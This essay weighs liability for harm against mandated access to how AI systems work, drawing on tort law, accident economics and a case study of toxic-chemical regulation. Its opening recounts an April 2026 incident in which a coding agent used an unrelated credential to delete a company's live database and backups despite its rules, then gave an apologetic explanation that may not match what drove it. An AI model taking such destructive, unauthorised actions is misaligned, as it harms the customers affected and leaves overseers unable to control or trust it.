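# Accountability for AI: liability for what systems do, or required access to how they work

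## The two routes and the law they draw on

AI accountability is the legal arrangements that make the people who build and use AI systems answer for what those systems do. Proposals mostly take one of two routes. Outcome liability is a legal duty to pay for harm that an AI system causes, whether or not anyone can explain the system. Mandated insight is any legal duty to let someone outside the company see how a system works, from the reason a bank gives a customer for a decision to an inspector's access to the model itself. Many countries have both.

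An incident from April 2026 shows how the two routes differ. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, was using a coding agent called Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. An agent is a program that takes actions for its user, such as running commands. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was working in a test copy of the software when it hit a problem with a login credential. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a block of storage that held the live customer database at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The backups were deleted too, all within nine seconds. Rental firms lost reservations, and some could find no record of people who had arrived to collect a car. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage. Railway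 later restored the data.

If one of those rental firms tried to recover its losses under outcome liability, a court would have to decide who pays. Anthropic is the developer, meaning it trained the model. Cursor's maker and PocketOS are deployers, meaning they used a model they did not train. Railway's system carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. Under mandated insight, an investigator would try to find out why the agent used that key and who could have foreseen it.

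Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, asked the agent why it had made the deletion. It replied apologetically, "I guessed instead of verifying." Crane's public account relied heavily on this explanation, and Futurism called the account not wholly reliable for that reason. A language model produces a confession the way it produces any other text, from patterns in its training data and the conversation so far, so the confession may not match the computation that led to the deletion.

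### Accountability as a relation

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applied this definition to AI, starting from Magna Carta. In 1215 the actor was the king of England and the forum was a body of twenty-five barons. Any four of them could bring a grievance to the king and claim redress, backed by the barons' soldiers. Kun argues that there is no accountability without sanctions. He also adds a last step, in which the developer changes the system, because the purpose of accountability is to improve future conduct.

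Under this definition, outcome liability supplies the sanction and mandated insight supplies the information. Two of Kun's cases show what happens when one is missing. For about a decade, the school district in Houston, Texas, used a proprietary algorithm to score teachers by their pupils' test results, and the scores fed into dismissals and merit pay. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software calculated the scores, so teachers had no basis for disputing a bad one. The teachers eventually won in court, and the district dropped the algorithm.

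The hiring-software company pymetrics did the reverse and helped outside auditors with its code. The auditors checked, among other things, whether the company correctly tested its models against the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that flags harm when employers hire one group of applicants at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. The company passed. If it had failed, the agreed penalty was that the findings would be published after it had 30 days to fix the problems. The audit gave the auditors plenty of information but carried a rather light penalty, and the audit itself would have paid a rejected applicant nothing.

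Kun sometimes writes as though the AI were the actor that the forum questions and punishes. This doesn't work legally, because a model has no money to lose. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, made a similar point in September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson regards agents as tools and suspects companies of describing them as persons to escape blame. From here on, the actor is always a company or a human being.

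### Four standards of liability

Most claims for compensation after an accident fall under tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Its standards of liability differ mainly in how much a plaintiff has to prove about the defendant's conduct, and so in how much the plaintiff needs to know about that conduct.

Negligence is liability that depends on showing that the defendant took less than reasonable care. A shopkeeper who leaves spilled oil on the floor all morning has to pay for a customer's broken wrist, but one who mops it up promptly probably does not. An analysis in Lawfare points out that a company owes this care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so negligence already covers the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Negligence is hard to prove, though, because the plaintiff has to identify something the company should have done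 differently, and the company has the records. Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which one side can make the other hand over documents and data, helps only after the plaintiff has sued. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article that defends negligence as the main basis for claims against developers, proposes that a plaintiff could reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness where a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would or plainly fails legitimate expectations of safety. The rental firms might also need the article's proposal to extend the general duty of care to some purely economic losses, such as missed bookings, which the duty covers much less fully than harm to people and their property.

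Strict liability holds defendants responsible for harm they cause, however careful they were. A contractor who blasts rock for a new road must pay for a neighbour's cracked wall even if the crew followed every rule. The neighbour has to prove that the blast cracked the wall, but the contractor's reasons for blasting that way do not matter. If a strict rule covered AI agents, a rental firm would have to prove that the deletion caused its loss, but would not need to examine Claude's inner workings. The drawback is that careful companies pay as well as careless ones, which affects how much care each finds worth taking.

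Vicarious liability makes one party liable for wrongs that another commits while acting for it. The standard example, which appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*, is an employee who negligently crashes a company car on company business. The employer may have to pay, however carefully it chose and trained the driver, though ordinarily not for wrongs outside the scope of the job. This rule is hard to apply to an AI agent because somebody must first show that the agent acted carelessly, and it is unclear what carelessness means for a program. A court could compare the Cursor agent with a competent human engineer or with other coding agents. Scope is a smaller problem. Courts often treat a job done badly as still part of the job, so PocketOS may not escape liability by saying that it sent the agent to work on a test copy and never on the live database.

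A product defect is a flaw in manufacture, design or warnings that makes a maker liable under product liability law. If one kettle in ten thousand has a bad weld and its handle comes off, that is a manufacturing defect. If every kettle of that model vents steam onto the user's hand, the design is defective, and if the leaflet doesn't say that the lid gets hot, the warning is defective. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of US law, the plaintiff must show that a commercial seller sold the product in a defective condition and that the defect caused the injury, but need not show negligence. Design defects are harder to prove than this summary suggests. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that in 1998 the American Law Institute, whose guidance US judges often follow, changed its test for design defects to one that weighs a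 product's risks against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence. Manufacturing defects are rare in AI models because every copy of a model has the same weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine its outputs. A complaint about a model's behaviour is therefore nearly always about its design or warnings, so the plaintiff again has to ask what the developer could have done instead.

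### Degrees of insight

The mildest form of required access to how a system works is an explanation, a statement of why the system gave a particular output, written for the person affected or for a court. For example, a bank that turns down a loan application may tell the applicant that her income was too low.

Published documentation gives more people access, since anybody can read it. Kun describes model cards, which report how a trained model performs in the settings where people will use it, and datasheets, which record where training data came from and how its makers cleaned it. But these documents describe a system in general, so a rental firm would learn little from them about what happened on April 24.

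Logs would give it much more information. A log can show each command the agent ran, when, and with whose permission. In Ferguson's words, "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need records of who authorised a task and what limits they set on it. For many current models, a log can also include visible reasoning, the intermediate text a model writes before it answers or acts, often called its chain of thought. This reasoning comes closer to a motive than a list of commands does, although it may omit part of what drove the action.

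With query access, outside testers can give a model their own inputs and study the outputs. Kun traces the method to studies of discrimination in which two people who differ only in, say, ethnicity approach the same landlord. Testers could give a coding agent a hundred dummy projects, each containing a stray key, and count how often it uses the key. White-box access also lets testers examine the model's weights and internal activity.

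Inspectors with deeper access still need the shallower kinds. Claude's weights contain no record of PocketOS's files, so an inspector with the weights but no logs could not tell where the agent found the key. Even with perfect logs of one accident, an inspector would have little idea how often future agents will do the same.

White-box access is also useful only if someone can understand what is inside the model. Interpretability researchers work on this by studying a model's internal computations to learn what they represent and do. Interpretability is easy to confuse with explaining a decision. An applicant can be told that she was rejected because her income was too low without anyone looking inside the model, while a researcher who finds the part of a network that tracks income may still be unable to say why she was rejected.

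Current models are opaque because their developers cannot read the reason for an action off the weights, even though they can print out every weight and repeat any calculation. A programmer can often find the reason for a program's action in a line of code, but nobody wrote a model's behaviour in. Training adjusted the weights until the outputs scored well. Interpretability researchers can make out parts of how models work, so Kun overstates a little in saying that the inner workings of much AI are beyond even professionals. But no developer has a full account of how its best model arrives at what it does.

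Opacity would matter less if these systems could do less. A spam filter may be as hard to interpret as a chatbot, but it can only sort mail into folders, so its owner can list every way it might go wrong. Nobody can do that for an agent that makes plans and carries them out with whatever tools it finds. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, observes that AI systems can act in ways that nobody explicitly programmed and that neither developers nor deployers entirely foresee, which weakens the link between human intention and harm that tort law relies on. The PocketOS case fits this description. By Crane's account, the agent had explicit safety rules and nobody had asked it to delete anything. Coding agents are useful largely because they can find ways around obstacles, and this one did so by using somebody else's key. A developer could fairly say that it did not foresee this particular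 deletion, but it would have a harder time saying so about deletions in general, since Crane could point to earlier reports of Cursor ignoring its users' rules.

### An early comparison

In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) made one of the first direct comparisons between explanation and other ways of holding AI to account. The working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, most of them at Harvard, asked when the law requires humans to explain themselves and whether AI systems could do the same.

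The group considers an explanation useful if it lets an observer judge how much a particular input influenced the output. It might list the main factors in a decision, show whether changing one factor would have changed the result, or account for different treatment of two similar cases. The group found that society tends to demand explanations when a decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, knowing that it was wrong would be useful, and there is reason to suspect an error. US law requires explanations unevenly. A judge must give reasons for a criminal sentence, but nobody can compel a jury to say why it believed a witness. The group noted that the defendant's explanation is irrelevant under strict liability.

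They thought that AI could meet the human standard in most cases without anyone inspecting the model's internals. To test whether race affected a loan decision, for example, an investigator can run the application again with only the race changed. In their formal version, an AI system gives an output *ŷ* for an input *x*, and a separate explanation system offers a simple, readable rule that predicts *ỹ* for the same input. The explanation is faithful if *ỹ* equals *ŷ* at *x* and still does when *x* changes slightly. Since anyone can count how often the two agree, a regulator could require faithful explanations in a fixed share of cases, and the company would keep its trade secrets.

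The group compared explanation with two alternatives, theoretical guarantees and statistical evidence. Theoretical guarantees are proofs that a system follows its specification, as with encryption. They are the best option, but most real problems are too messy for them. Statistical evidence measures overall performance, for instance whether an automatic landing system has fewer accidents than human pilots. The group paired statistical evidence with strict liability. Such evidence works where people can define a bad outcome completely and can tolerate waiting for some bad outcomes to count, though people cannot use it to assign blame for any one decision. Explanation suits problems where the objective is unclear or the inputs may be faulty.

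They recommended that, for the time being, AI systems should have to explain their decisions wherever the law would require a human to. Requiring more would cost money, burden small companies and push designers towards systems that are easy to explain but work less well. Some products, such as toasters, don't need to explain their decisions at all. They also advised designers to store the data from each decision so that others could later reconstruct and examine how it was made.

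The group had in mind systems that approved loans, supported doctors' diagnoses or drove cars. Much of its argument rests on the loan case, where the inputs are known fields on a form and the output is a yes or no. The group conceded that explanation gets harder when the relevant factors emerge only later, in litigation. That is the normal situation with an agent. No one at PocketOS would have listed "key in unrelated file" as a factor to track. To rerun the episode with one thing changed, an investigator would have to rebuild the agent's whole working environment, including the database it deleted. This is awkward for the group's scheme, because it prescribes explanation for loosely specified problems, which are the ones where an explanation is hardest to prepare.

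Their comparison of humans and machines is also out of date. They counted the ability to explain a decision afterwards as a human strength, though an unreliable one, since people are bad at reporting their own reasons. They thought AI systems could explain their decisions only if engineered in advance to do so, but that those explanations would be accurate. Language models now explain themselves on request, and the PocketOS confession is unreliable in the same way the group thought human explanations were.

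The group's advice on storage is much more convincing. It pointed out that courts can already draw inferences against a party that cannot produce the information a case needs, or hold that party liable for unreasonable record-keeping. If a deployer keeps no logs of its agents, a court may therefore hold the missing logs against it.

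## How each route changes a developer's choices

If courts hold missing logs against a deployer, other deployers have a reason to keep logs. Economists of accident law mostly study effects like this, where a company changes its behavior before an accident because of what it expects to pay after one. They judge a liability rule less by how well it compensates victims than by how much care it prompts and what useful activity it discourages.

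### Four considerations

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Shavell (1983) gave four considerations for choosing between lawsuits after an accident and safety rules before one: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether whoever causes the harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Regulation as Shavell means it goes further than required access, because a regulator can order a company to take a precaution as well as inspect what it is doing.

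The case for liability is stronger when companies understand a risk better than officials do. A company that must pay for accidents has a reason to use what it knows, even if officials don't know it. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Weil (2024) applies this argument to frontier developers. He expects regulators, who know less than the labs, to make some rules too strict and others too lax. Ramakrishnan agrees that companies have most of the expertise but worries that everyone else therefore relies on them to discover the dangers. The companies don't know enough either. A haulage firm knows what worn brakes do, but Weil himself says that nobody yet knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe.

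Regulation has an advantage over liability when a developer could not pay for all the harm it might cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a power company with $100 million in assets, which may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage because it can lose only the $100 million. Such a company is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Frontier developers are much richer, but the worst harms people fear from their models are also much larger.

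The chance of a lawsuit varies with the harm. A family that has read a chatbot's messages to a relative knows whom to sue. But if a thief uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*). There may be no one who can sue over election interference. Weil accepts this limit and adds a less direct case. If Meta publishes a model that helps rival labs catch up, and another company then rushes out a system that injures people, no court is likely to make Meta pay.

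Liability usually costs less to administer than inspection, because courts act only when someone complains of harm, while inspectors have to visit careful companies too. Shavell counts lawyers, the litigants' time and the courts among the costs of liability. The saving may be small for frontier AI. Only a handful of companies train these models, so there are few to inspect, and one lawsuit over a model's design could need many expensive experts. Strict liability would make the lawsuits cheaper, because a court would not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in such a technical field.

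Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical accident and that serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct rules. Frontier models can cause both. A coding agent that wipes a customer's files causes a fairly ordinary accident, while a model that helps someone make a pathogen is closer to the hazards that governments regulate. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that neither system is better in general and that using both usually beats using one, because regulators lack information and companies facing only liability take too little care when they may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

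### When the harm exceeds the firm's assets

Ramakrishnan uses an example to show how limited assets distort a firm's choice. A developer worth $5 billion has a model that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 2% if the developer spends nothing on safety, and the developer can choose among three safety regimes that reduce it. Society's expected cost is the safety spending plus the remaining risk multiplied by $200 billion. Under strict liability, the developer's expected cost is the safety spending plus the remaining risk multiplied by $5 billion, because it cannot lose more than it has.

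| Safety spending | Remaining risk | Expected cost to society | Expected cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2% | $4,000m | $100m |
| $10m | 1% | $2,010m | $60m |
| $50m | 0.5% | $1,050m | $75m |
| $200m | 0.1% | $400m | $205m |

Society does best with the $200 million regime, but the firm chooses the $10 million one. Moving up to the $50 million regime would cost the firm another $40 million and cut the risk by half a percentage point, which is worth $1 billion to society but only $25 million to the firm.

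In Shavell's 1986 model, *x* is the cost of care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, *ℓ* the loss and *y* the injurer's assets. The efficient level of care, *x\**, minimises *x* + *p(x)ℓ*. If a risk-neutral firm under strict liability has assets smaller than the loss, it minimises *x* + *p(x)y* instead, so it takes less care the poorer it is, and none if it is poor enough. With Ramakrishnan's figures, a firm worth less than $1 billion would spend nothing. One worth more than $37.5 billion would choose the $200 million regime, even if it could pay for less than a fifth of the damage. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has far more than that to lose, so strict liability would work well enough on it in this example.

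Strict liability can fail to encourage safer choices when the possible damage exceeds a developer's assets. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to prefer the safer release, because either accident would take everything it has.

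Negligence can do better than strict liability because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing, even if the catastrophe happens. Suppose courts treat the $50 million regime as reasonable care. The $5 billion firm can then spend $50 million and be safe from liability, or spend $10 million and face a total expected cost of $60 million. It chooses the $50 million regime, and the risk is half what it would be under strict liability. The firm's chief lawyer can also tell its leaders that good safety practice may save the company from bankruptcy, which would not be true under strict liability.

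If courts instead require the $200 million regime, the best one for society, the firm stays negligent, because complying costs $200 million and being negligent still costs $60 million. No threat of compensation would make this firm spend more than $60 million. Ramakrishnan writes that a negligence rule gives it a significant incentive to adopt the $200 million regime as well as the $50 million one, but on his own figures that incentive is far too weak. Even among richer firms, a negligence rule has only a narrow advantage over strict liability. With a negligence rule, a perfectly informed court could get any firm worth at least $30 billion to adopt the $200 million regime, compared with $37.5 billion under strict liability.

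Courts also have to notice the difference between one safety regime and another, a condition Ramakrishnan states himself. If a jury is sure to condemn a firm that spent $10 million, spending $50 million instead pays off only if juries would then clear the firm more than 60% of the time. If juries cannot tell the two regimes apart and clear both equally often, the firm is better off with the cheaper one.

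Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, found a further weakness. A negligent defendant can escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened anyway, and the usual economic model leaves this out. For the firm that spends $10 million when courts require $50 million, half of the 1% risk would have remained even with proper care. If courts could identify those accidents and excuse the firm for them, being negligent would cost it only $35 million, and it would stop complying. Once they included causation, they found that a negligence rule could do better than strict liability, worse, or the same.

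If a model is opaque, nobody may be able to tell whether more testing would have prevented an accident, so the outcome of a lawsuit depends heavily on who has to prove it. Ramakrishnan expects judges to help plaintiffs, as they have elsewhere. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. A developer that expected such a ruling would again compare $50 million with $60 million.

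### Whether to release a model at all

Weil's main argument for strict liability is about an earlier choice, whether to train or release a model at all. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for a general audience, he imagines running someone over in his SUV. A court would ask whether he was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. He expects courts to treat developers the same way, checking whether they did the standard testing but not whether they should have released a system they understood so poorly. He would apply the strict liability that covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as using dynamite or keeping tigers.

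Ramakrishnan's figures can illustrate the argument. A developer rich enough to pay for the whole catastrophe has already adopted the $200 million regime, and the remaining 0.1% risk amounts to $200 million in expected harm. If the model would earn $300 million before safety costs, the developer would gain $100 million from releasing it, and outsiders would bear the expected harm. Strict liability would stop the release, but negligence would not if courts look only at precautions, because the developer has taken them all.

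Ramakrishnan argues that courts can find a developer careless for releasing a dangerous model at all, not only for taking too few precautions. Judges have said similar things about other activities. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone*, a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead said that they had taken reasonable precautions. He thinks a jury would punish a company that admitted releasing a model it could not control.

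This shows that negligence law can apply to the decision to release a system, but not that it will do so reliably. The cricket club won its case because the risk was so small. Ramakrishnan accepts that courts sometimes dismiss claims that an activity was negligent in itself. If developers expect courts to dismiss such claims, the possibility of a different ruling won't restrain them much.

He objects that strict liability makes developers pay for all of the harm while they collect only part of the benefit. Suppose users of the model in the example would gain $500 million beyond what they paid for it. Releasing the model would leave the world $400 million better off, but under strict liability the developer would still expect to lose $100 million and would not release it. A general-purpose model can also do harm by being useful. Ramakrishnan imagines one that teaches programming so well that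 a novice learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. He expects a strictly liable developer to make its model refuse too many questions, such as those about safe doses of a common medicine.

Weil answers that governments should reward those benefits directly, with grants, tax credits or prizes, and still charge developers for the harm. He adds that developers may often find ways to reduce the risk without losing much of the benefit. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how a model treats a particular request. Even a heavily subsidised developer would save money by having the model refuse to write code that one user in a thousand might misuse. To offset this, the government would have to reward individual kinds of answer, which no agency is likely to manage. Ramakrishnan's objection seems right for everyday questions, where developers decide case by case what their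 models will answer. It is less persuasive for a model that could cause a catastrophe, because society may want the developer not to release it.

A narrower rule could apply strict liability only to especially dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could define them. An AI system that can attack a power grid by itself probably qualifies, but a system that finds weaknesses in complicated code might help defenders more than attackers. To decide which systems count, courts would have to weigh risks and benefits much as they already do in negligence cases.

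In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) points out that lawmakers have to agree on roughly how dangerous AI is before they can decide which costly precautions to require, but experts disagree enormously about the danger. This problem applies to regulation as much as to negligence. Liability lets lawmakers leave open the question of how dangerous AI is, because a company whose system turns out to be harmless will pay nothing.

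The developer still has to estimate the risks itself, though. If the $5 billion firm believed every risk in the table was a tenth of its actual size, it would expect the $10 million regime to save it only $5 million, so it would spend nothing on safety. Weil suggests compulsory insurance, which would add an insurer's own estimate of the risk.

### What a developer wants to know

Liability affects what developers find out as well as what they build. Weil argues that strict liability rewards a company for discovering new ways to make its models safer, since fewer accidents mean fewer payments. Under negligence, a company that follows established practice is already protected. By this argument, strict liability would give a developer a financial reason to fund interpretability research even if no law required it to explain anything. That reason may be weak where competitors could also use the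 results. Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that liability alone does not solve the problem of public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay for them.

Liability can also give developers a financial reason not to find out whether their models are dangerous. A developer that tests a model for dangerous behaviour can use the results to show that it was careful, but a plaintiff can use the same results to show that the model caused the harm and that the developer knew it might. Knowing of the danger can also expose the developer to punitive damages, which are extra payments meant to punish. Ramakrishnan compares this with lawsuits over toxic substances, where companies have had good reason not to study their own products. Makers of many dangerous products test them partly because regulators require it.

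Switching to strict liability would not solve this problem. The company's knowledge would still affect punitive damages, and evidence that its model caused the harm would become more damaging to it, because the plaintiff would have to prove little besides causation. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If customers use the model through the developer's own servers, logs may show who used it in a cyberattack, but if anyone can download it, the victims may never find out which model the attacker used. The developer therefore has a reason to choose the riskier release. Under negligence, it at least has to consider that a jury might find that choice careless.

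Negligence suits also bring facts to light. Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira make this argument in their information-production theory of liability. To prove negligence, a plaintiff has to find out which precautions the company considered, what its staff warned about and why its managers went ahead. A plaintiff under strict liability can skip much of that work. The facts a negligence suit uncovers can lead regulators to act. Lawyers investigating car accidents, for example, have helped start recalls. The facts can also harm the company's reputation, and Ramakrishnan cites several empirical studies that found this harm to be a stronger deterrent than damages.

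The two rules probably differ less in practice. Plaintiffs have a reason to look for bad conduct under either rule, because evidence of it can increase what a jury awards. Ramakrishnan also thinks it unfair to make an injured person with a strong claim investigate further for the public's benefit. And most claims settle, so a lawsuit may end before anyone examines the evidence in open court.

Discovery can force a company to hand over test results, but only from tests it chose to run. Plaintiffs will therefore learn most about dangers that the developer had already investigated. For poorly understood risks, such as a model evading its developer's control, the tests that were never run may matter more than the results disclosed.

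### What required access adds

Mandated insight can deal with part of this problem because it can apply before anyone is hurt. A law can require a developer to run a test and show an outsider the result, whether or not a victim could ever sue. Such a law also works on a company that could not pay for the harm. If an inspector found the $5 billion firm using the $10 million safety regime, a regulator with the power to block the model's release could insist on the $200 million one, which no award of compensation could do.

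Required access alone would not lead a developer to spend more on safety. If the law only requires a firm to publish which safety regime it uses, the firm's expected costs stay the same, so it has no new reason to spend more unless customers leave, investors object or officials step in. Even more demanding rules don't charge a company for the risk that remains after it complies, and Weil argues that it then has little reason to go further.

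Somebody also has to understand what the company discloses. Ramakrishnan notes that many leading outside evaluators used to work at frontier labs, and some probably still own shares in them. Evaluators also depend on the labs for access, which gives them a reason not to offend the labs. A legal right of access would remove that dependence, but it wouldn't create more people able to judge a frontier model. A regulator who cannot interpret the test results might even approve a dangerous model, and its developer could then use that approval to defend itself before a jury.

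Insight can be especially useful to courts. The $5 billion firm adopted the $50 million regime only if juries could tell it apart from the $10 million one. If developers had to record their safety measures and test results in advance, juries could compare one company's care with another's. Ramakrishnan also suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that injured someone and had not hired independent experts to look for that kind of danger. This would give companies a financial reason to investigate the dangers of their systems.

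Ramakrishnan has become more favourable to rules of this kind. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that prescriptive regulation might be premature and that lawmakers should build on tort law. By 2026 he thought that highly dangerous capabilities were emerging and that independent bodies needed legal power to check developers' work before it caused harm. His reasons include developers' incentive not to investigate and the limits on what they can pay.

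### Developer or deployer

A developer knows how it trained and tested the model, while a deployer knows who is using it and for what. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that obtains a model's weights and trains the model further to diagnose rare diseases. If the university does this carelessly and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis, he thinks the university should pay, and the developer should not unless it had reason to expect the carelessness. Courts have treated component makers similarly when another company built their sound components into a defective product. A component maker can hardly insure against every product that might contain its part, and a general-purpose model has far more possible uses than most components.

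If the deployer was careful too, this approach may leave nobody liable. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill to cover that situation. In his example, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and it steals people's identities and hides the theft. The developer would be liable if the victims showed that the conduct would be a civil wrong if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. A rule like this might encourage developers to disclose dangers, since a deployer that has received a clear warning can no longer claim the harm was unforeseeable. It might also encourage developers to warn about everything, which would be less useful to deployers.

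A deployer that expects to pay for a model's mistakes has good reason to ask how the model behaves. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two diagnostic models. One would lead to ten payouts a year and the other to two, at an average of $500,000 each. The safer model would save the hospital $4 million a year, so the hospital should be willing to pay up to that much extra for it. But if the hospital cannot tell which model is safer, it will pay the same for either, and the developer of the safer one will earn nothing extra for the added safety. The hospital should therefore ask for error rates, records of past incidents and permission to run its own tests. It could also ask the developer for an indemnity, a promise to cover the claims. A developer that knows its model is unreliable would charge a lot for that promise, so the hospital could learn something about the model's reliability from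 the price.

Contracts can prevent this from working. A large developer may offer every customer the same terms and refuse to negotiate with a small one. The terms may forbid customers to publish test results, so each hospital has to discover the same fault for itself. They may also cap what a deployer can recover from the developer, which leaves the deployer with most of the loss and the developer with little reason to fix the model. A deployer with few assets may not ask many questions, since it could not pay a large judgment anyway.

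Intermediaries make bargaining harder still. PocketOS used Claude through Cursor, so any promise it obtained about the agent would probably have come from Cursor's maker rather than Anthropic. But a contract between two companies does not normally take away the rights of someone who never agreed to it. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, the general duty of care does not come from a contract, so a stranger whom the agent injured could still bring a negligence claim against Anthropic, whatever its terms said about liability to customers.

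## Toxic chemicals: both routes applied to one industry

Economists have checked some of these predictions against American factories that use toxic chemicals, because Congress imposed both routes on them within six years. Outcome liability came first. In 1978 chemicals seeped out of Love Canal, an old industrial landfill in Niagara Falls, New York, and President Carter ordered the evacuation of 900 residents. Congress responded in 1980 with the Superfund law, which makes the companies responsible for a contaminated site pay to clean it up. Liability is strict, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces it. Most states passed their own versions for the many sites the federal programme does not cover.

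Congress added a disclosure requirement in 1986, two years after gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than two thousand people. *Disclosing Toxic Releases to Reduce Pollution* explains that manufacturers must report each year how much of each listed chemical every factory releases into the air, into water or onto land. The EPA publishes the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory. Most of these releases are legal, and the reporting law itself does not limit them or charge manufacturers for them.

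### Strict liability and spills

The state versions of Superfund allow a useful comparison because they do not all use strict liability. Twenty-seven states had it in 1987 and forty by 1995, while the rest required proof of negligence. *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (Alberini and Austin, 1998) compares chemical spills in the two groups between 1987 and 1995, using a federal database of reported accidents. States with strict liability generally had 30 to 70% more spills than negligence states with similar amounts of industry.

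States with many spills have more reason to adopt a strict law, which could explain this pattern even if the law did not make things worse. Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, tried to allow for this. They counted the people injured in spills at plants, and in a plain comparison, states with strict liability again looked worse, with more than twice as many injuries. They then estimated how likely each state was to have a strict law, given factors such as its spills and injuries the year before, and used that probability in the comparison in place of the law itself. With this change, they estimated that a state with strict liability would have about half as many injuries as a similar state without it.

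The estimate deserves some suspicion because it swings from double to half when the method changes. It is also only as good as the model of why states adopted the law. It may be less certain than it looks, because Alberini and Austin could not get their software to make the usual correction for estimating the result in two stages. Among states with strict liability, they found that injuries fell by only about 10% for every five years the law had been in place, and that calculation did not allow for nationwide trends. In the published version, Alberini and Austin (2002) concluded that strict liability makes releases both rarer and less severe. That is probably right, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

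The 1999 results fit the theory's prediction that companies too small to pay for a spill take less care. In states with strict liability, 1% more small manufacturing plants (those with fewer than 20 employees) was associated with 1.24% more injuries, while the number of larger plants had no detectable association with injuries. In negligence states, injuries rose with the number of larger plants instead. This contrast is roughly what one would expect from Ramakrishnan's example of the $5 billion developer, which took more care under negligence.

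Alberini and Austin suspected that large companies were deliberately handing their dangerous work to small ones. Allied Chemical had done so before Superfund existed, when it subcontracted production of the pesticide Kepone in 1973 to Life Sciences Products, a small firm owned and run by two former Allied employees. Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant, and its emissions occasionally halted traffic in the neighbourhood. The EPA fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the firm was worth $32 at the time and never paid.

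It is hard to tell how often this happened under the state laws. The 1998 paper gives evidence against it. Small plants made up about two-thirds of plants in both groups of states, and their share rose only from 67% to 70% over the period, even as many more states adopted strict liability. But a 2001 draft by Austin and Alberini suggested that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes without becoming more numerous. The number of employees is also a crude measure of what a company can pay, since a plant with 15 workers may belong to a very rich corporation.

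### When the parent company is out of reach

A Supreme Court case made it possible to test the effect of thin assets more directly. A corporation's owners are not normally liable for its debts, even when the owner is another company. If a subsidiary goes bankrupt and leaves a contaminated site, its parent company usually loses only what it invested. Before 1998, federal appeals courts in some parts of the country made an exception under Superfund if the parent controlled the subsidiary, or in some places if it merely could have. The Supreme Court rejected both exceptions in *United States v. Bestfoods*, making a parent liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud, or had operated the polluting plant itself.

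In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) used the inventory's figures for 1994 to 2003 to compare plants in regions where the ruling gave parent companies new protection with plants in regions where parents already had it. The data covered nearly 7,000 parent companies, many with plants in both kinds of region. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents gained protection increased their releases into the ground by 5 to 9% relative to the others. Plants without a parent company showed no such increase, so a local cause such as an economic boom is an unlikely explanation.

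The companies seem to have saved money by doing less to prevent pollution. The newly protected plants made 15 to 17% fewer production changes that reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment, and Akey and Appel found no detectable rise in output or employment. The extra pollution came mainly from financially weaker subsidiaries, where the parent's protection was most likely to matter. Releases rose about as much for chemicals known to harm people as for the rest.

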